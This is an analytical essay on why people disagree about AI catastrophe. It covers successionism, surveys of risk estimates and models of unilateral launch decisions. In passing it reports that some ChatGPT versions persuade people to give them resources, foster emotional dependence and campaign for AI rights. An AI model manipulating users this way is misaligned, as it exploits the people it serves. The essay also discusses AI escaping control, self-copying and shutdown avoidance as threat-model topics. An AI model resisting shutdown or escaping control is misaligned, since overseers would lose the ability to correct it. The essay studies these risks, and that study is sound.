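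Public statements may also exaggerate people's real views. In a summary of a podcast interview, Qureshi describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where start-ups can gain status by promising to automate all human labour. This pressure may lead cautious people to keep quiet and others to sound more reckless than they are. But according to the same summary, personal beliefs still matter because so few people can build frontier AI that what they happen to believe could affect decisions for all of civilization.

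### Precautionary values

Haggstrom objected to Bostrom that extinction would destroy much that people care about besides their own lives. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds several arguments against replacing humanity now. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. Nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy. Humanity could still choose to hand over power later, when it is wiser, but nobody could undo a handover that went wrong.

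The argument for waiting should appeal even to successionists. Someone who hopes AI will fill the universe with valuable experiences for billions of years loses almost nothing by taking another century to make sure it will. A successionist could reply that humans might destroy themselves first, for example with an engineered pandemic, and leave no successor. The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous the wait would be.

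In the previous section's example, a developer who cared only about humanity's long-run survival would launch once the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%. On the same assumptions, a successionist who also cared only about the long run, but counted 40% of takeovers as catastrophes, would launch once the probability of a takeover had fallen to about 2.4%, since 40% of that is roughly 1%. This successionist would be far more cautious than the person-affecting developer, who launched at 19%. Only someone who regarded nearly every takeover as good, or thought waiting was much more dangerous than the example assumes, would have a reason to hurry.

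Precautionary views can depend on forecasts too. Some people want to go slowly because they think the risk is high and that delay would reduce it, so good evidence of safety would change their minds. Others value human control for its own sake and would object to an AI government even if it were certain to be kind and competent. Neither view requires keeping humanity exactly as it is. The Vox reporter points out that people have always changed themselves, from the farming diet that reshaped their jaws to the algorithms that now shape their attention, and argues that a defence of humanity has to allow for this.

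In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, THE Journal reported. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

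The ranking covers how models should behave, not how much risk the company may take in building them. A company could adopt it in full and still release a model that it thought had a 10% chance of escaping control. An executive might also support the ranking out of deep concern for human self-government, or only because customers don't want software that refuses to switch off.

Andreessen objects to caution in general. He counts the Precautionary Principle (roughly, the rule that people should hold back from a technology that might do serious harm, even without proof that it will) as an enemy, and blames it for stopping the large-scale use of nuclear power. The example shows that caution can do harm, since more reactors could have supplied clean energy for decades. But a reactor accident differs from human extinction because it leaves survivors who can learn from it.

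### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge would be fair against someone who thought the suffering of a conscious AI did not matter, but it is less convincing against someone who just does not want AI systems to kill people. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to wipe out humanity and take the earth's resources, and he suspects that even Page would want humans to fight back. He also asks whether it would have been racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the objection to violent replacement comes from basic rights to life, liberty and property, which don't depend on the attacker's species.

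These rights do not rule out every kind of succession. If people gradually stopped having children because they preferred the company of machines, and AI systems peacefully took humanity's place, nobody would have violated anyone's rights. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace humans by force. Someone who objected to a peaceful succession would have to value the continuation of humanity itself, and a successionist could ask why that should outweigh the interests of AI minds that might be happier and far more numerous.

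The Vox reporter answers that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good reply to claims about what would be best for the universe, which has no interests of its own. But a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it. Two developers who understand each other perfectly could still disagree about whether there is a reason to create such minds. On a person-affecting view there is none, because minds that never exist are not deprived of anything. On a view that counts all possible minds equally, enough happy AI systems could outweigh humanity.

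### Whether AI successors would be conscious

Page, Sutton and Faggella all expect or hope for successors whose existence would be worth something, but an AI system that took over the world might be worth nothing if it experienced nothing. Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss this danger. They think consciousness appears once an intelligence becomes large and complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They do not explain what advantage a conscious system would have over an equally intelligent unconscious one, and without an advantage, competition would not favour it.

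Alexander is less confident. He thinks consciousness may come with any sufficiently advanced information processing, or with only a few kinds. He notes that it seems closely linked to brain waves in humans, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. He would also want successors to be distinct individuals with something like art and curiosity, and developers might lose these traits by optimising a system ruthlessly for one goal. He thinks making a successor people could be proud of takes the same work as making one they could trust.

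A successionist who wants consciousness to spread and a defender of humanity would both regard a universe of unconscious machines as a disaster. Both can therefore want to know which systems are conscious, though they would use the answer differently. Asking the systems is unlikely to settle the question. An AI can be good at winning people over without having experiences or understanding what makes a future good, and Kulveit observes that some versions of ChatGPT already persuade people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights.

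### Successionism as relief from discomfort

Kulveit also offers a psychological explanation of why successionism spreads. Most people who work on advancing AI know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic, and most people want to see themselves as good. The conflict causes discomfort that grows as powerful AI gets closer. Successionism removes this discomfort by presenting the possible catastrophe as an achievement. It holds that the future will be good, that history is moving that way, and that the people building AI are its heroes. Kulveit notes that people can get the same relief from believing that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first.

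The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. It also doesn't fit some successionists well. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, called future machines humanity's "mind children" decades before frontier AI labs existed. A psychological explanation of a view doesn't show that the view is wrong, and Kulveit, who considers successionism false and dangerous, argues against it separately. Critics could similarly explain concern about AI risk, for instance as a wish to have important knowledge that others lack.

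If Kulveit is right about some developers, they may have adopted successionism because of their work, which may make it less stable than a value they held for independent reasons. They might lose it if they changed jobs or if their employers gave them a way to slow down without sacrificing their careers. Interviewing the same researchers before, during and after their time at a lab could test this.

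## How much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe concerns values

When a developer launches a risky AI system, outsiders can infer only that its estimate of the danger was below its risk threshold. A lab with ordinary values might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and accept up to 5%. A lab with permissive values might put the chance at 30% and accept up to 40%. Both would launch, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. But if new evidence convinced both labs that the chance was 20%, only the permissive one would continue.

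Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two explanations fit the same observation equally well. People's statements can be just as ambiguous. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, notes that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think there is almost no risk or think people should ignore a real risk.

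### Telling estimates from thresholds

One way to separate differences in values from errors in estimation is to compare the probabilities that developers state with what they do. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned a chance of catastrophe of roughly 10% to 25%, yet their companies went on building more powerful systems. This doesn't show that their thresholds for acceptable risk are above 10%, because a threshold applies to the risk that a developer adds by going ahead, and these figures describe the risk from AI as a whole. Suppose an executive believes that the total risk is 20% if the company stops and 18% if it continues and does its safety work well. That executive would continue even with a threshold of zero.

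Stated probabilities are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean either extinction or a permanent loss of power. It lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists it as 50%. The latter paper also notes that Amodei's figure includes the risk of deliberate misuse.

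People with the same information can give different numbers. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star might answer 1/6, because they know of only one, while someone asked whether a star could come up might answer 4/6.

A more direct method is to ask developers at what probability of catastrophe they would stop development. The question has to specify the benefits of the system and how much safer a delay would make it, because the threshold depends on these as well as on values. Even then, nothing holds developers to their answers, and an executive who would accept a 20% risk has good reason to tell the public 1%.

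Sharing evidence provides a better test. If two developers come to agree about the risk, the benefits and the effect of waiting, but still choose differently, the cause is probably their values, their attitude to gambling or competitive pressure. If they still give different probabilities after months of discussion, their values may nevertheless be the same, since people often fail to agree on purely scientific questions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their scientific opponents, asking whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

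### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the arguments people make in conversation to find the sources of disagreement. They used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which date from April 2018 to March 2026. In these episodes, scientists, entrepreneurs and writers talk for two to three hours.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, and broke it down into conclusions and premises. They also added unstated premises that the guest's argument needed. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their versions with the source and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into five types. The table shows the results for the debate about existential risk, with examples adapted from guests' arguments on various AI topics.

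| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (values) | Destroying the foundations of society would be terrible | 16.6% | 11.1% |
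| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is not science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

For the last column, the models compared guests' 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with their 106 pessimistic ones, pairing every two that came from different speakers. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions. For each contradiction, the models identified the premises that clashed. They labeled a clash a root disagreement if it would remain whichever of their other disagreements the speakers settled.

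In an average pair, causal claims and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root disagreements. Values made up 11.1%, less than their share of the premises. Values made up 16.0% of all disagreements, almost exactly their share of the premises. Guests therefore disagreed about values fairly often, but many of these disagreements seemed to follow from other disagreements. For example, two people may disagree about whether AI is an emergency only because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

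The method does find value disagreements where they are prominent. Values made up 29.6% of the root disagreements when guests discussed AI and human relationships, compared with 6.7% in the debate about jobs.

Koçak and colleagues illustrate the debate about existential risk with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found three root disagreements between them:

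- **Pace:** LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves.
- **Recovery:** LeCun thinks good AI systems could defeat rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance.
- **History:** LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy's argument implies that this record is no guide to disasters from which nobody can recover.

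Four more disagreements, such as whether better AI is also safer AI, depended on the disagreement about pace. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men's values do not conflict, since both consider human extinction unacceptable.

That may be true, but the extracted arguments don't establish it. None of the premises listed for either man is about values, so the models had no values to compare. The two conclusions are also logically compatible. A system with a 1% chance of escaping control isn't guaranteed to be safe, but some people would still call the risk manageable. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates do differ greatly, since Amadori and colleagues list LeCun at 0% and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Almost any threshold for acceptable risk would lead them to opposite choices. Between people whose estimates are closer, the same conclusions could reflect different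 thresholds.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction, accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. Their check did not cover the later steps, in which the models labeled which premises clashed, what type each clash was and which clashes were roots. The evidence that those steps are reliable is how often the models agreed. In the debate about existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both located a clash in exactly the same premises about 60% of the time. When they found the same clash, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time. Errors on this scale could matter for a category as small as 11%.

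The values category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which is a standard of evidence. It also includes a clash between Verdon and Bostrom over whether risk estimates justify action, which the models had labelled "epistemic" (about knowledge) before Koçak and colleagues moved it to values. Verdon and Bostrom might disagree about how good the estimates are or about how much risk is acceptable, and only the second is a value difference. The true share of value differences could therefore be lower or higher than 11.1%.

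### Forecasters who tried to understand each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The median sceptic put in 80 hours of work, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

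The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Argument explains only part of the drop among the concerned, since three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

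Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants also found no test that would soon settle the matter. One of the best questions they considered was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By their own forecasts, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

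Much of the disagreement concerned timing. The concerned group estimated a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics estimated 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

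Rosenberg and colleagues connect these forecasts to different starting assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in long theoretical arguments. The two groups could differ in these ways even if they shared the same values. Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem by Robert Aumann which implies that perfectly rational people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability if they began with the same prior beliefs, but these two groups began with different ones.

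Some sceptics were also less tolerant of risk than their low estimates might suggest. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That sceptic could agree on what to do with a concerned participant whose estimate was much higher.

Koçak and colleagues overstate what the project shows when they cite it as independent support for their conclusion on the grounds that unstated values had months to come out. The participants were estimating the probability of a defined event, and a successionist could give the same estimate as someone who dreads extinction. The project does show that people can disagree enormously about the risk without differing in values, but it does not show that these participants had the same values. Rosenberg and colleagues note in a footnote that not every participant would necessarily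 have regarded displacement by AI as a bad outcome.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' estimates of the risk also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If these researchers all had the same values and would all accept a risk of up to 5%, they would still split roughly in half over whether to go ahead. But the question combined extinction with loss of power, and a successionist might count some losses of human power as successes.

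Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking about values. Field asked 111 AI experts when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Answers could range from never to as fast as possible. The experts also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who said never.

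Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner and to think others overstate the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent favoured caution and knew more about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

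The results suggest that people want AGI early because they think it is safe, but the results would look much the same if people persuaded themselves that AGI is safe because they want it early. The sample is also weak evidence about the whole field, because only about 10% of the people Field invited responded and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

A much larger University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers found them divided over AI's effect on society, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Whether researchers think that effect will be good depends on both what they expect to happen and what they value. None of these results includes the highest risk that respondents would accept, which is needed to separate their forecasts from their values.

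Amadori and colleagues sort experts by their predictions about AI. Some expect whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate the world, some expect humanity to lose control of it, and some expect AI to replace much human labour without transforming civilization. The first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will progress and differ mainly over whether developers will be able to control it. Sorting people by their predictions could hardly reveal groups with different values, so it is unsurprising that forecasts again appear central to the disagreement.

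### Where value differences could go unnoticed

Most public disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to concern how AI will develop and what it will do. There is much less evidence about the people who decide on launches, since few podcast guests, and probably few survey respondents, run a frontier developer.

Koçak and colleagues compared Sam Altman's views on jobs with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expected AI to eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements were about values: whether the change is desirable on balance, and whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action if it harms many of them. This is a single example and isn't about catastrophe, but it shows how value differences can emerge once people agree on part of the forecast.

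Some evidence suggests that leading developers share ordinary values about extinction. Amadori and colleagues note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. A convinced successionist would probably not have signed it, but the statement sets no threshold for acceptable risk, and the signatories gave up little by signing.

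Another difficulty is that guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, the highest share of any premise type. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered these premises and included them in the comparison. But a model can only supply a value that makes the argument work, and it will probably supply a conventional one. If a guest argues that AI is safe enough to build, the model may add the premise that extinction would be terrible, even though the argument would work just as well for someone who thought extinction only mildly regrettable.

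People with taboo views also have good reason not to state them on a podcast. The AI company researcher who told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be okay said it over drinks. In a recorded interview, the same person could have said instead that the risk was low.

Averages can also mislead when any one developer can act alone. Suppose nine of ten developers have the same cautious values and the tenth would accept almost any risk. Only 9 of the 45 possible pairs of developers would differ in their values, but the tenth developer could still impose the risk on everyone.

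Values may also become more important as evidence accumulates. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, and one of them has a threshold of 1% for acceptable risk and the other 10%. The developer with the lower estimate goes ahead and the other stops, no matter who has which threshold. If tests then convinced both that the risk was 5%, the developer with the 10% threshold would go ahead and the other would stop, because they would agree about the risk but not about how much risk is acceptable.

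### How wishes and interests shape estimates

Someone who badly wants to launch a system has a motive to believe that it is safe. When asked to explain the decision, that person may sincerely cite the belief without mentioning the wish, and an observer would record the explanation as a forecast. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions.

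Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs in Coordination Games*, show mathematically how wishful thinking can make people disagree even when they start with the same beliefs and see the same public information. The people in their model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so they choose their beliefs partly for comfort. They cannot believe whatever they like, but within limits they can decide how reliable the public information is. Each person chooses the belief that maximises

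(AU + ψEU)/(1 + ψ)

AU is how well off the person expects to be, given the chosen belief. EU is how well off the person will really be, on average, after acting on that belief. ψ (psi) is the weight the person puts on real results. People judge the information correctly when ψ is very large, and distort their judgment as far as the limits allow as ψ approaches zero. Under some conditions, some people overrate the information while others who are otherwise identical underrate it.

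Everyone in this model has the same preferences, so it does not directly describe developers with different values, but it is easy to extend. Suppose two labs both start with a risk estimate of 10% and have a launch threshold of 5%. A safety test then points to a risk of 2%. One lab is eager to launch, gives the test three times as much weight as its earlier estimate, and arrives at 4% (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%). The other is reluctant, gives its earlier estimate three times as much weight as the test, and arrives at 8%. Only the eager lab launches. In public, they would argue about how reliable the test is, and the method of Koçak and colleagues would probably classify their disagreement as factual or causal.

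People have less reason to resist wishful thinking when accuracy brings them little reward. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked for decades, but optimism can help a lab raise money and recruit staff today. A catastrophe would harm the lab's leaders too, which gives them a reason to be accurate, but that reason is weaker if they think rivals will go ahead whatever they decide.

Some evidence suggests that interests affect estimates. Koçak and colleagues found that guests who did technical work in industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. But optimists may be more likely to join the industry, and people who build AI systems may know more about how safe those systems are.

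Rosenberg and colleagues also mention motivated thinking as one possible reason why months of discussion changed so little. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers suspect that participants trusted their peers to notice important new evidence, though a wish to fit in could have the same effect.

People's interests can raise their risk estimates as well as lower them. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a reader pointed out that if people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history. The superforecasters, by contrast, would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

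Researchers could check whether self-interest biases risk estimates by asking labs to assess the same system under different developers' names. If a lab estimated a 2% chance of losing control when it thought the system was its own, and a 10% chance when it thought a rival had built it, its interests would be affecting its judgment. Rewarding people for accurate short-term forecasts might reduce the problem, because they would lose rewards when comfortable beliefs made their forecasts wrong. More test results might not help much on their own, since a lab that wants to launch can find reasons to distrust unwelcome results.

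## What happens when the developer with the most permissive values can act alone

Even if their risk estimates were free of wishful thinking, developers would still make honest mistakes and want different things. If each of them can launch a system alone, either their mistakes or their differing values are enough to produce launches that most of them oppose.

### Two groups of five developers

Two hypothetical groups of five developers are each deciding whether to take a risky step. The developers in the first group all want the same thing, and the step has a true value of −1 for all of them, but each estimates this value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The developers in the second group make no errors but want different things, so their valuations of the step vary, following a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.

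In both groups, a developer acts if it puts the value of the step above zero. The calculation from the unilateralist's curse therefore applies to both, and in each group at least one developer acts 58% of the time.

If both groups honestly share all their evidence, the five errors in the first group partly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.447. The shared estimate is above zero only if the average error is greater than 1, which is 2.24 standard deviations and happens about 1.3% of the time. In the second group everyone already knew the facts, so sharing evidence changes nothing and someone still acts 58% of the time.

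Real developers probably differ in both ways. Suppose half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from error and half from values:

1. Before pooling, the total variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as in the other two groups, so someone acts 58% of the time.
2. Pooling averages the five errors, which cuts their variance from 0.5 to 0.5/5 = 0.1. All five developers now share a single error with a standard deviation of 0.316.
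3. Their values still have a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.707. If the shared error happened to be zero, each developer would hold back with probability F(1/0.707), or about 0.921. All five would hold back 66% of the time (0.921^5), and someone would act 34% of the time.
4. The shared error makes the step look better or worse to everyone at once. Averaging over all the sizes it could have raises the 34% to about 37%.

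Even perfect knowledge of the facts would only bring the figure down to 34%. The same calculation for other mixtures gives these results:

| Share of variance due to values | Someone acts, before pooling | Someone acts, after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 58% | 9% |
| 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 50% | 58% | 37% |
| 75% | 58% | 49% |
| All | 58% | 58% |

Value differences would not be harmless even if values played only a small role. The last column rises fastest near the top. If values account for only a tenth of the variance, someone still acts 9% of the time after pooling, about seven times as often as when values play no part. Koçak and colleagues found that values accounted for 11.1% of disagreements in their podcast study, but that is not a share of variance, so it can't be used to look up a probability in the table.

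If the developers in the first group make fresh errors each time, the chance that someone has taken a bad step rises to 93% after three such decisions, and any of the five could be responsible. In the second group, the chance stays at 58% if the steps are alike and values stay the same, because either the same developer or developers act every time or nobody ever does.

This affects how much restraining one developer would help. In the second group, past decisions would show who the most permissive developer was, and stopping that developer would cut the chance of a launch from 58% to 18%. In the first group, past decisions don't show who will be too optimistic next time, and stopping any one developer would only cut the chance to 50%. A developer that is consistently bold doesn't necessarily have permissive values, though, because it may overrate its own safety work every time.

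### Who regrets the step

When someone in the first group acts, the most optimistic developer has estimated the step's value at about +0.6 on average. It then discovers that the value is −1 and regrets acting. When someone in the second group acts, the most enthusiastic developer also values the step at about +0.6 on average, but it gets what it expected and has no regrets. The other four developers lose about 1.1 each. If gains and losses can be compared between developers, the group as a whole loses about 4.

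One way to tell value disagreement from estimation error is to ask whether the actor would take the step again if it knew everything the others know. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, would probably have said no. He realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he told no one because he saw this as a threat to mankind. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

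Both were mistakes about facts. A colleague who wanted Britain to have the bomb regardless of what Germany did could have learned the same things and stayed.

The test has to distinguish regret about the decision from dismay at bad luck. Suppose a developer with a risk threshold of 20% correctly estimates that a system has a 10% risk of catastrophe, launches it, and a catastrophe follows. The developer may be horrified and still think that the gamble was reasonable at those odds. The launch would have resulted from an estimation error only if the true risk had been above the threshold, say 30%.

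A developer may not regret a launch that harms the developer itself, either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that some actors may knowingly accept a real risk of their own death or permanent loss of power, for example in a military conflict or when success would bring very large benefits. It also mentions fierce competition. A lack of regret therefore doesn't prove that a developer has unusual values, since a cautious developer might stand by a dangerous launch if it thought a rival would have done something worse.

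### Why some auction winners overpay

In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to bid the most, so the winner often pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as its moral counterpart.

Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which people in 12 classes made sealed bids for jars of coins and other objects. Each jar was worth $8, but the bidders didn't know this. Their average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

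A jar was worth $8 to whoever won it, which economists call a common value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), gives the example of dealers bidding for a raw diamond, which will sell for the same price once cut, no matter which dealer buys it. Its example of a private value is a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. Learning that the other bidders wanted the dinner less gives the winner no reason to expect to enjoy it less.

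The Academy's more technical *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) expresses the difference in a formula. Suppose two companies bid for an oil lease with an unknown value β, and their estimates of it are θ₁ and θ₂. If the first company wins, it can infer that the second had a lower estimate, and it should lower its own:

E[β | θ₁, θ₂ < θ₁] < θ₁

The left side is the value the first company should expect once it knows it has won. With private values, θ₁ is what the prize is worth to the first company, and learning about θ₂ doesn't change that. The first group of developers resembles the oil companies, and the second resembles the bidders for the dinner.

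When values are private, it is usually good for an auction to give the prize to whoever values it most, because the losers keep their money. The comparison fails when a developer launches a dangerous system because it values the launch most. That developer imposes the result on everyone who valued the launch less, and does not compensate them.

Most auctions involve both kinds of value. Companies that bid for a gas field all care about how much gas it holds, but some can extract the gas more cheaply than others. An overoptimistic company may therefore outbid one that could extract the gas more cheaply. Offerman and Goeree (2002), in *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, ran such auctions in a laboratory and found about as much inefficiency as theory predicted. Releasing information about the common part of the value reduced the inefficiency, but by less than predicted.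 If developers also made imperfect use of shared evidence, the mixed group's chance of a launch after pooling would be higher than 37%.

Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that the winner's curse describes AI well. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) found that people overbid substantially when they were uncertain about the value of a prize, but not in equivalent auctions where they were uncertain about a probability. Developers disagree largely about probabilities, so honest overoptimism might lead to fewer launches than experiments with jars of coins suggest. The reassurance is weak, because the chance of losing control of a new AI system is much harder to define and estimate than a probability in a laboratory. If the finding did apply to AI, differences in values would account for a larger share of the remaining bad launches.

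### Weitzman's free driver

Developers choose whether to launch, and also how far and how fast to go. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied a choice of this kind in geoengineering, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Rough estimates put the cost of offsetting this century's expected warming at about $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford. A country with extreme heat might want a lot of cooling, while others might fear what the particles would do to their weather.

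Weitzman is concerned with the free driver, the actor who wants the most of something that is cheap to produce and affects everyone. This actor therefore sets its level for everyone. The term contrasts with the free rider, a frequent concern among economists, who enjoys something costly that others pay for.

In his model, the citizens of country i prefer a level of cooling xᵢ, and the actual level is y. They lose

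- λ(y − xᵢ) if there is too much cooling for them
- (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if there is too little

The number λ (lambda) describes how bad too much is compared with too little. Weitzman suggests a value of 3/4, which makes each unit of excess three times as bad as each unit of shortfall. Any country can add particles, and he assumes that no country can remove them. The actual level is then

y = max xᵢ

This is the level that the most enthusiastic country prefers, and every other country gets more than it wants.

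Weitzman proves that a voting rule would give the level with the smallest total loss. Under this rule, raising the level needs the support of at least a share λ of voters, and lowering it needs at least 1 − λ. If λ is 3/4, three-quarters of voters must approve an increase, but one-quarter can force a reduction.

The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the level goes up by one small unit, and let s be the share of people who wanted more. Each of them gains 1 − λ, and each of the others loses λ. The increase is good overall if

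s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ

which simplifies to s > λ. An increase therefore reduces the total loss exactly when more than a share λ of people want it.

For example, suppose five countries of equal size prefer levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and λ is 3/4. Without any agreement, the fifth country sets the level at 10, which is 10, 9, 8 and 7 units more than the others want. The total loss is 25.5 if each country counts once. Under the voting rule, four of the five countries (80%) would support a rise from 0 to 1, which is enough, but only three (60%) would support a further rise to 2. The level stays at 1, where the total loss is 3.75, the lowest possible. The fifth country could not raise the level by pretending to want 100, because the rule counts only how many voters want more.

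The rule also resembles the formula for the risk threshold p*. Suppose a yes-or-no step would benefit some people by B each and harm the rest by L each. The gains outweigh the losses if the share of people harmed is below B/(B + L), which is the formula for p* with shares of people in place of probabilities. If L is nine times B, the step is worth taking only when more than 90% of people benefit.

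### How much depends on the assumptions

Weitzman calls his assumptions very strong. He assumes that everyone has the same λ and differs only in their preferred level, and that losses rise linearly, so overshooting by two units is exactly twice as bad as by one. He also assumes that the particles cost nothing and that different people's losses can meaningfully be added together. Finally, he assumes that countries agree in advance to obey the vote, though he admits he has no good answer for why they would.

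The first assumption fits AI developers badly. A developer who thinks a takeover would be 99 times as bad as success would be good would want a 99% majority, while one who thinks it would be 4 times as bad would want an 80% majority, because they disagree about λ. Weitzman suggests that countries could settle λ at a convention held long before anyone knew which of them would want geoengineering. Developers with firm moral views already know which side they are on, so it may be too late for them to choose a rule without knowing whom it will favour.

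The assumption that losses rise in a straight line also fits extinction poorly, because extinction is a single enormous loss and nobody would be left to vote to lower the level again.

But the result that the most enthusiastic actor sets the level requires only that this actor can act easily and that nobody else can stop or undo the action. It holds even without a shared λ or linear losses. The problem Weitzman identified is therefore better supported than the exact majority needed to solve it.

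It is also hard to get the free driver to accept a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding the fifth nation from the vote might be fair and could encourage others to obey. Seeing the other four vote against the project might make the fifth nation reconsider if it is mistaken about the climate, but if it simply prefers a colder planet, it loses little by being excluded.

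### Free driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested Weitzman's prediction with University of Bologna students, who played in groups of six two-person teams. In each of 15 rounds, a team could add between 0 and 15 units to the group's total. Two teams had a preferred total of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. Each team started a round with 150 points and lost 4 points for every unit it added and 10 for every unit by which the total missed its preferred level. The instructions did not mention the climate.

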